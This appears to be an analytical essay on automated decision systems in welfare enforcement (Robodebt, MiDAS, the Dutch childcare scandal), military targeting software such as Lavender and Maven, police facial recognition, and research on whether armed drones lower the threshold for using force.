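In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Parliament never voted on changing the law to allow averaging.

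By January 2017 the press had run many stories about false debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers attacked the scheme's critics. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry, and Social Services produced a new in-house legal opinion defending averaging as a "last resort". In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers cited that report against critics until the scheme ended.

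The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected the debts of the people who had appealed but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to get a more authoritative ruling, but it did not. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few other recipients would have known about them.

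The department had a strong incentive to concede individual cases, because the average debt was about A$4,000 and a binding ruling against averaging would have ended the scheme. In 2018 outside solicitors wrote a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. The government did not settle a second case, Amato, until the Solicitor-General had also advised against averaging. In settling, it accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. It announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and agreed to refunds the following year.

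### Officials and victims since 2023

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, found that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions in its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. All the investigations that followed from the Royal Commission have ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

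The victims are still waiting for much of their compensation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement with A$475 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and an earlier A$112 million. People who had paid wholly unlawful debts can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments to continue until March 2027 and individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

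The debts harmed some people in ways that later refunds could not undo. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother who had just finished maternity leave, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. According to Canberra Daily, this left her unable to afford medical care for her sick daughter.

### Michigan's fraud software and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

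Michigan went further than Australia by automating accusations of fraud. The 2008 recession hit its unemployment agency hard, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The agency then introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. As with Robodebt, failing to respond counted against claimants. According to a federal appeals court's 2019 ruling in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics, the software sent suspected claimants a questionnaire and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days.

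From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings without human backup and falsely accused about 20,000 people, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings the state had re-examined were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also re-examined about 28,000 findings that had involved some human work. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that it had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year.

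The error rate was therefore about half as high when staff were involved, although they may also have worked on different kinds of cases. Their involvement was still a poor safeguard, since the agency reversed almost half of these findings. If the same rate held for all 28,000, Michigan falsely accused about 33,000 people in total. According to Bridge Michigan, the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

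The penalties were also heavier than Robodebt's. Michigan law then allowed a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had been fined tens of thousands of dollars. Some faced criminal charges. Appeals were slow, and the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

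The law and officials caused more of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than software did. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to select applications for closer checks, and not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. But the model did not determine what parents had to repay. Officials interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not document a small part of their own contribution to the childcare bill had to return the whole year's allowance, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this "all or nothing" rule until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency, and refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they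 accused of intent or gross negligence.

Many of the Dutch decisions correctly applied an unreasonable rule, so a perfectly accurate model would not have protected these parents. It would have found more people with missing paperwork, and officials would have demanded tens of thousands of euros from them too. An error rate like Michigan's would therefore reveal little about the Dutch case. After a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, the government resigned and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

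| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of error | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones | 93% of re-examined automated fraud findings were wrong | No comparable rate |
| What people had to pay | The claimed debt plus 10% | The claimed overpayment plus up to four times as much | Often a whole year's allowance |
| End of the practice | 2019, after about four years | 2015, after almost two years | 2019, after more than a decade |
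| Compensation | First settlement in 2021, second in 2026 | Settlement after nearly nine years | Flat payments announced in 2020 |

### Australia's automated benefit sanctions

Australia has also automated penalties for job seekers. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, applies to people who must search for jobs or attend appointments in return for benefits. Government-contracted employment companies record demerits for missed tasks. After five demerits, job seekers enter a "penalty zone" if officials judge them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third cancels the payment, which cannot resume for four weeks.

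Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if a job seeker in this position had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official could decide not to cancel, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up the same afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the responsible agencies had not changed the software. An official still considered whether the job seeker had an excuse, but the software cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded a failure. It made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the employment department paused cancellations in July 2024.

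The software was only part of the cause. The department told the Ombudsman that it had never intended the amendment to change existing practice, so officials might have ignored their new discretion even without a computer. But automation made the change easier to miss, because nobody had to decide on the penalty.

Many of these people would have kept their payments if officials had applied the discretion lawfully. The department offered compensation only to people in that position, and by December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 (68%), according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Officials reviewing the cases after a public scandal may have been more lenient than their colleagues would have been in 2022, but even a much lower share would mean that many people lost their income only because no official had considered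 whether to let them keep it.

Suspensions raise a similar problem. In the penalty zone, an alleged failure stops a person's payment immediately, while other job seekers get five business days to give a reason. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officials investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the penalty zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were medical problems and confusion about what the person had to do or when. An official could have learned these things in a telephone call before the payment stopped.

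The known problems extend beyond the 964 people. In 2025 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused more penalties because of failures affecting over 10,000 people, according to ACOSS, a national body for welfare organisations. Consultants who reviewed the system that year could not vouch for its decisions. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government promised A$44 million in response, mostly for human decision-makers. The department resumed two of the paused penalties on 26 October 2026 and expects to resume the rest in early 2027.

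The compensation process has also shifted the burden of proof onto job seekers. Those who want to dispute a refusal or claim for further losses have to find records from several years ago. The Ombudsman considered this unfair because the agencies had made the mistake.

### Weaker cases and real overpayments

Robodebt expanded the use of coercion. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have completed fewer than 90,000 between July 2015 and November 2019. Even if every review had led to a debt, around four-fifths of the 433,000 people given debts under Robodebt would not have received one under the manual process.

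Those added cases rested on weaker evidence. Manual reviewers had started with the files most likely to reveal a debt and then checked them, but Robodebt added less likely files and dropped the checks. The Royal Commission thought the manual reviews had probably already found most of the money owed for the years they covered. Some of the added cases were also trivial, since debt collectors had to recover any debt of A$20 or more. The scheme did not replace anything harsher, because people faced the same demand for repayment as before, with less help and a penalty the department could add without evidence of wrongdoing.

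Governments still have reason to recover overpayments, because money paid in error can't be spent on someone else. People do misreport their income, often by accident because their pay periods don't line up with benefit fortnights. Some Robodebt recipients did owe money, so the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts was not all false. The Federal Court's settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amount the government had recovered from them. In Michigan, the agency confirmed 52.5% of the fraud findings that had involved some human work.

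Matching tax data is a sensible way to look for such debts. The department could have let software choose the files and still asked employers for pay records before claiming any money. It would then have recovered real debts without billing people like the woman in the example. But officers would have had to work on each disputed case, and the government's projected savings depended on avoiding that work.

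## Software that picks out people to arrest, deport or strike

The Australian government already had the names and records of everyone it might bill under Robodebt. Armies, police forces and immigration agencies often don't know who or where their targets are, and finding out takes skilled people a long time. That limits how much force they can use, however willing they are to use it.

Israel reached this limit in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. The Israeli air force ran out of vetted targets within a week, according to The Irish Times (2024), and for the rest of the 34-day war it hit only positions that the fighting had exposed. Intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* recalled the same problem in Gaza, where the air force, making 100 to 200 strikes a day, had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and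 ten days in 2021.

Vetting was slow because analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date, according to The Washington Post. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve the target. In the worked example's terms, the army could see only a small share of its possible cases.

Targeting software speeds up the choice of targets in roughly the same way for armies and police forces. It takes in data such as phone records or photographs, scores or matches each person or place, and lists the strongest results. One person approves a name on the list, and another acts on it. If the software produces scores, the institution also chooses the cut-off, so it can lengthen the list by lowering the cut-off, without new evidence.

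### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army, the IDF, uses a system called the Gospel to propose buildings and other sites to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said the army used to identify 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. That is a 730-fold increase, but the first figure may describe peacetime work and the second a wartime emergency. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, gave a lower estimate in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He thought 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at least 50 times as fast.

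A second system, Lavender, reportedly rates people. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software learned the characteristics of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or frequently changing phones could raise the score. At its peak, Lavender's list held 37,000 names. Other software alerted officers when a listed man came home, and the air force bombed the house.

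About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, officers checked several hundred of the names and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt the rest without examining the evidence behind them. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. The true number was probably higher, because the list was longest when the cut-off was low.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Washington Post's sources said vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. They also said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, reduced this to one at the start of the war, and sometimes used none. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, which a few officers could finish in a week, and 185,000 hours at five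 hours each.

The IDF denies most of this. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that it has no AI system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The first two claims are hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which one of its commanders described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people make the final decision.

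The army acknowledges using AI to produce targets quickly and publishes strike totals. The 37,000 names and the 20-second checks come from anonymous testimony, which Fortune (2024) said it could not verify. The Washington Post's separate reporting makes it hard to doubt that Lavender exists and scores people. But no one has published how often analysts rejected a target, which would be the best evidence of whether their approval was a real check.

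If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army lowered its threshold. One said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days without enough "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Lowering the cut-off added police officers and civil defence workers, for whom the case was weaker. Many of the junior militants, whom one officer called "garbage targets", were trivial by the army's earlier standards, under which it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders.

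Commanders also changed rules that did not depend on Lavender's scores. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted, when it had previously allowed none. The IDF says that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually.

### Whether the lists or the decisions came first

Published strike totals help separate the effect of the software from the effect of the orders. The table combines figures from +972 Magazine; *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm; and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

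| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2012 | 8 | 1,500 | 188 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 (start) | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | 52 | Over 1,000 | About 20 |
| Iran, 2026 (first month) | About 30 | 13,000 | About 430 |

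Israel was already using software to generate targets in 2021, but it struck fewer per day than in 2012. In 2023 the pace was highest in the first five days, when the army hit 2,687 targets, or 537 a day. According to The Washington Post, the army was then using a list that analysts had compiled over years, and it turned to the Gospel software when that list ran low. So Israel's leaders chose this rate of bombing before they needed the software to find more targets.

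But the software probably made the bombing last longer. In earlier wars the air force ran out of targets while bombing at less than half this pace, but in 2023 it was still bombing after five weeks. The software also let the army carry out some orders that would otherwise have been impractical. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, but its analysts did not know who most of the junior members were.

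Once the army had plenty of targets, its supply of bombs became the main limit on strikes. One of Abraham's sources said the army stopped bombing junior militants at home after a week or two, mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah. Other officers said the practice continued for longer.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the resulting software works. The software combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources. Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. An operator selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel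 and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, a European general said "we are moving from ten targets a day to 300" and hoped for 3,000. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. After three weeks, the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

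Having Maven did not by itself lead the United States to carry out hundreds of strikes a day. Central Command already had the software in 2025, when the United States bombed the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, and hit about 20 targets a day. The pace was higher in Iran partly because Iran is a much larger country with far more to bomb, but also because of what the president had ordered.

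Israel's preparations for the same war suggest that target lists and decisions to go to war can reinforce each other. According to a military source in ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, Israel's list of Iranian targets grew by hundreds of percent in less than a year because intelligence officers expected another war after the one in June 2025. The head of Israeli military intelligence then showed the list to American agencies, and the source said it gave them confidence in what Israel could do. An Israeli military source has an obvious interest in saying this, but a long, detailed list plausibly makes a war look easier to win.

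It may also make a war look more successful than it is. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces. In the decision rule, this error overstates B, the benefit of each strike, and counting targets encourages it. A member of the Israeli targeting unit told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

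*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials have confirmed that Maven identified targets in Iran and helped choose weapons. Much less is known about how people check the targets. The Economist reports that in both armies people approve each one, except in extreme circumstances such as defending against many missiles at once. Neither army has published how long approval takes or how many targets people reject. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the degree of human oversight in Iran is unclear.

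### Better identification and civilian deaths

Supporters of these systems argue that they save lives, because an army that knows which building holds the rocket launcher doesn't have to bomb the whole street. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", and The Economist judges that the American and Israeli systems are far better than their predecessors at limiting civilian deaths per strike. One officer who used Lavender trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

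Even if the software makes each strike more accurate, total civilian deaths can rise. If each strike kills half as many civilians but an army carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians die. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. More strikes could explain that increase even if each had become more accurate, so the finding is evidence against the claim that Maven made the campaign safer overall, but weaker evidence against the claim that it made each strike more accurate.

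Some of the tools were also crude. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit estimated how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. The software showed a green light if it estimated occupancy at 25% or less. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. The soldier said calling residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

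Long lists also go out of date. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile, probably American, hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. The site had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base, and The Economist suggests that nobody had rechecked it. Israeli analysts found the same problem in Gaza, where families had moved into buildings that Hamas had left. Software can add thousands of entries with little effort, but people still have to recheck them, and an official told The Economist that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by 90%.

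### Live facial recognition in Britain

The case for better identification is stronger in British policing, where mistakes are easier to count and correct. London's Metropolitan Police park camera vans on busy streets. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist, mostly of people wanted by the police or the courts, and alerts officers when the similarity score exceeds a cut-off. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

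The force's annual report for the year to September 2025 gives these figures:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | About 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

The police put the false alert rate at 0.0003% of all faces scanned. About 1 in 200 alerts were false, which is the relevant figure for someone the software has flagged. That is still far lower than any error rate reported for Lavender. Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, which is worrying, but the sample is very small.

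The arrests come to fewer than three a day, and the police were already looking for most of the people arrested. The cameras therefore seem to have expanded enforcement mainly by making wanted people easier to find, without lowering the standard for arresting them. More than half of the alerts did not end in arrest, but this does not show how often officers declined to make an arrest, because some people are on the watchlist only so that officers can check that they are obeying court conditions.

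Officers do not always correct the software's mistakes. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime, after a false match. They held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identification. Even so, a false match in London usually delays someone by only a few minutes, and the person can argue with the officer.

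### Deportation lists in the United States

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Axios cited unnamed officials, and the department has not published how many visas it revoked because of an AI search.

Court records provide much better evidence about a simpler search, in which the Department of Homeland Security ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got around 6,400 matches. An official testified that 10 to 20 employees had done this in two or three weeks. In one case, an official received a spreadsheet of 734 students and replied within a day, which allowed at most two minutes per student. His reply was an instruction to terminate all of their records, which put their right to stay in the country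 in doubt.

This was name matching, which needed no AI. Like Robodebt's averages, a match could not show that someone had done anything to justify the penalty. Some students had only a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. After many students sued, the government began restoring the records in late April.

The order to make more immigration arrests clearly came before the newest software. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made roughly 300 arrests a day in late 2024 and more than 1,000 a day by June 2025, according to agency records published by the Deportation Data Project. The White House had demanded 3,000 a day. ICE had long used case-management software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, but a prototype of the new system it ordered in April 2025 was not due until that September.

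The demand for arrests then gave ICE a reason to want longer lists. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE was using a Palantir tool that shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a score for how likely each person is to live at the address. ICE has not published how many of these targets its officers reject.

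## Armed drones and the decision to use military force

Targeting software helps an army carry out a bombing campaign that its leaders have already ordered. Armed drones could affect the earlier decision about whether to use force at all, because a state can attack with them without putting its own people in danger. Critics argue that this makes war too easy to choose. Their argument has four steps:

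1. A drone has no pilot on board, so an enemy who shoots it down kills nobody.
2. Leaders who use drones therefore have fewer deaths to explain.
3. Voters who see fewer of their own soldiers die are less likely to oppose an attack.
4. Leaders who face less opposition order more attacks.

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) collects several versions of this argument. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks politicians take war less seriously when they can avoid writing condolence letters. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps call the problem a moral hazard, an insurance term for taking more risks when someone else will bear the loss. With drones, that would be foreign civilians. In the decision rule, a drone cuts r, the danger to the institution's own people, to almost nothing, and critics expect a, the political damage, to fall with it.

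The first step is true, but how much it matters depends on what the drone replaces. A drone is far safer for the attacker than a ground raid, but only slightly safer than a crewed jet bombing militants who have no air defences, since the United States has lost very few pilots in its recent wars. Cruise missiles have no pilot either, and the United States fired them at al-Qaeda bases in 1998 but did not keep up the attacks, whereas its drone campaigns lasted for years. So the pilot's safety probably doesn't fully explain those campaigns. A drone can also watch a house for hours and fire when the operator chooses, which raises p, the chance of hitting the right person.

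### Whether voters prefer drone strikes

The second and third steps rest largely on research into wars fought without armed drones. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose. But Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that Americans will tolerate a fair number of casualties in a war they expect to win.

Walsh and Schulzke tested the effect of drones directly by randomly assigning people to read one of three versions of a mock news story. The story said that the United States planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version. They ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and again on 1,202 people recruited online.

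Many people supported the attack in all three versions, though support was somewhat lower for paratroopers than for drones. After adjusting for age, party and other characteristics, the odds that someone would give the attack the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers in the representative sample, and 35% to 37% lower in the online one. Without the adjustment, the difference in the representative sample was only borderline statistically significant. Support for drones and crewed aircraft did not differ significantly in either sample, which makes sense if people think of all air attacks as fairly safe for the attacker.

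People who read about paratroopers expected more American casualties than those who read about drones, but not more civilian deaths or a lower chance of success. Concern for soldiers therefore seems the most likely reason for the preference for drones, although the drone group had been told explicitly that no American would be at risk.

Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments came closer to measuring the threshold by varying the peaceful alternatives to force. If drones make people willing to fight unnecessary wars, they should increase support most when a peaceful solution is available. Support was about the same for drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops regardless of the alternatives.

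They also found that support for an attack falls as civilian deaths become more likely. A drone strike can therefore still lose leaders public support, even though it puts none of their own soldiers at risk. But this restrains leaders only if voters hear about the civilian deaths, and a strike in a remote area with no American troops nearby may get little news coverage.

### The weather experiments

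Even the modest preference for drones may come from a flaw in the experiments. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, explain that changing one detail of a story can change what readers believe about the rest of it. For example, leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in unusual danger, so someone who reads about a drone attack may picture a different enemy from someone who reads about paratroopers.

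Suppose 70% of people would support attacking a dangerous terrorist group and 50% would support attacking a minor one, whether the army used drones or paratroopers. If 80% of those who read about drones imagine the dangerous group, but only 40% of those who read about paratroopers do, and the rest imagine the minor one, support will be 66% for drones and 58% for paratroopers. Drones would appear to add eight points of support even though nobody cared which the army used.

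McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed this problem by leading people to believe that the weather had determined whether the army used drones or ground troops. People could not infer from the weather how dangerous the enemy was or how much the mission mattered. Across three experiments, support for military action was no different with drones than with ground troops. Walsh had co-written the earlier book, so he was in effect correcting his own result.

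This is strong evidence against the third step, at least for the decision to launch an attack. Paratroopers are in more danger than drone operators whatever the weather, so if voters gave that danger much weight, the preference for drones should have remained. A small preference could still have gone undetected, but the original preference was also small.

*Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) reports a survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. People in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional operations. Reminding them that drones protect soldiers did not significantly increase support, possibly because many already knew this. Ethical and moral objections reduced support.

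None of these experiments can show what happens after soldiers start dying. Mueller's evidence concerned wars already under way, and Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that a war can be popular at first and lose support once losses actually occur. A campaign fought with drones avoids those losses. Drones may therefore help leaders more in continuing a war for years without much opposition than in starting one, and a survey about a single planned attack would not measure this effect.

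### Attitudes to weapons that choose their own targets

A human operator still decides when an ordinary armed drone fires. Surveys usually find that people dislike autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. But *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024), a survey experiment with Americans, found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more or fewer errors than weapons with human operators. Support rose when the autonomous weapons were more accurate. The study found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove the opposition.

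Horowitz (2016), in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, had earlier found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops. So public opposition is unlikely to block these weapons for long. A government could overcome much of it by claiming that its weapons rarely make mistakes, and voters would have trouble checking this, since armies seldom publish error rates.

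### What officers and experts would do

Officers and officials, rather than voters, usually decide whether to carry out a particular strike, and they may want to protect their own people whether or not the public would punish them for losses. Drones could therefore lead to more strikes even if the critics are wrong about voters.

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, asked 78 American officers and 303 members of the public whether they would recommend an attack on a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. He varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed bombers or special forces on the ground. In every version, the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success. In a second survey, he asked 1,609 people whether they approved of the plan and varied its chance of success.

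| | Drones | Crewed bombers | Ground forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who would launch the attack | 63% | 31% | 8% |
| Public who would launch the attack | 57% | 52% | 61% |
| Public who approve, high chance of success | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Public who approve, low chance of success | 40% | 20% | 16% |

The officers strongly preferred drones, and a third of those offered a drone mission cited its low risk to American forces to explain their answer. Each group had only about 26 officers, so the true percentages could be about 20 points higher or lower, but the gap between drones and ground forces is too large to be due to chance.

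The gap may still exaggerate how much force drones add. Some officers who rejected the bomber or ground mission indicated they would have accepted a drone, and one suggested a cruise missile. The survey counts such an officer as refusing to attack, but if drones did not exist, he might have attacked the same plant with a missile. The drone would then replace another weapon rather than lead to an additional attack.

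The surveys of the public conflict. The smaller one found no significant preference among the three methods, while the larger one found a clear preference for drones. The larger survey told people the chance of success, so they did not have to guess it from the method, but they could still have guessed at other differences between the missions. The chance of success also mattered more than the method. More people approved of sending ground forces on a mission likely to succeed than of sending drones on one likely to fail.

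The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked a broader group about a milder use of force. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017) describes a survey about sending aircraft into disputed territory, with a 50% chance that the other side would shoot them down. It covered 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of whom had served in the military, along with 259 Americans and 263 Indians recruited online. All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reported that almost 70% of those surveyed would send drones and 38% would send crewed aircraft. (CNAS's text says that support among the American public "dropped by 10 percent" without drones. This is probably a misprint, because CNAS calls a later gap of 27 points much smaller.)

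Lin-Greenberg also ran wargames in which seven teams of people with military experience had to choose an aircraft to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp near a hostile border. Six teams chose a drone, and the seventh wanted to send a drone and a crewed plane together. Every team cited the danger to the crew. The wargames do not show that drones led to extra missions, because the teams had to plan a flight and could choose only the aircraft.

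Iran may have flown drone missions that it would not have flown with crewed aircraft. It had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have spied on Pakistan, but it rarely sent them across the border. After Iran built up its drone fleet, it sent drones into Pakistani airspace several times in 2017. That fits the idea that drones lower the threshold, although Iran could also have had new reasons to spy on Pakistan that year.

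### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did nothing visible in return. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents suggest that the absence of a crew can keep a crisis from getting worse. But Russia might have reacted more strongly to the loss of the jet simply because it was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down.

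In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) used the same 28 players to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard. He assigned them to mixed-rank teams of three to five and told each team that it was planning for an American commander during a crisis between two invented countries. A hostile country had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. He told four teams that it was a drone and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

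None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike. They suggested diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Several players joked about the loss, and one said that "we are not going to war over a Predator". All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

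There were only seven teams, but all three in the crewed group proposed strikes and none of the other four did. If three of the seven would have proposed strikes whatever the aircraft, the chance of random assignment putting exactly those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3%. The assignment was not completely random, though, because four people who turned up without registering formed their own team.

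Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 military officers using a similar scenario. They again chose milder responses when the enemy had shot down a drone, even compared with versions where the pilot survived. The deaths in the wargame therefore do not fully explain the difference.

Leaders have sometimes reasoned the same way. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said that a pilot on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a strike.

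Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make military confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. The CNAS survey is consistent with this. Among the Americans recruited online, 72% would shoot down an intruding drone and 45% a crewed aircraft. If one of their own country's aircraft were shot down, 64% would retaliate for a crewed plane but only 23% for a drone. Both differences were smaller among the Indian respondents, and neither was statistically significant, so this restraint may be weaker in countries used to border clashes.

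Whether drones make war more or less likely depends on how much they increase the number of confrontations and how much they reduce the chance that each one leads to war. If drones tripled the number of confrontations but made each one a fifth as likely to lead to war, wars would become rarer. If confrontations increased tenfold with the same reduction in risk, wars would become twice as common. The surveys and wargames can't show how large either effect is.

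The evidence for restraint also covers only incidents in which a state loses an unmanned aircraft. A state whose citizens die in a drone strike has no similar reason to show restraint. Militant groups in Pakistan or Yemen could seldom threaten American forces in return, so for those campaigns the finding that drones make the use of force more frequent matters much more than the finding about escalation.

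### Strike counts and what would have happened without drones

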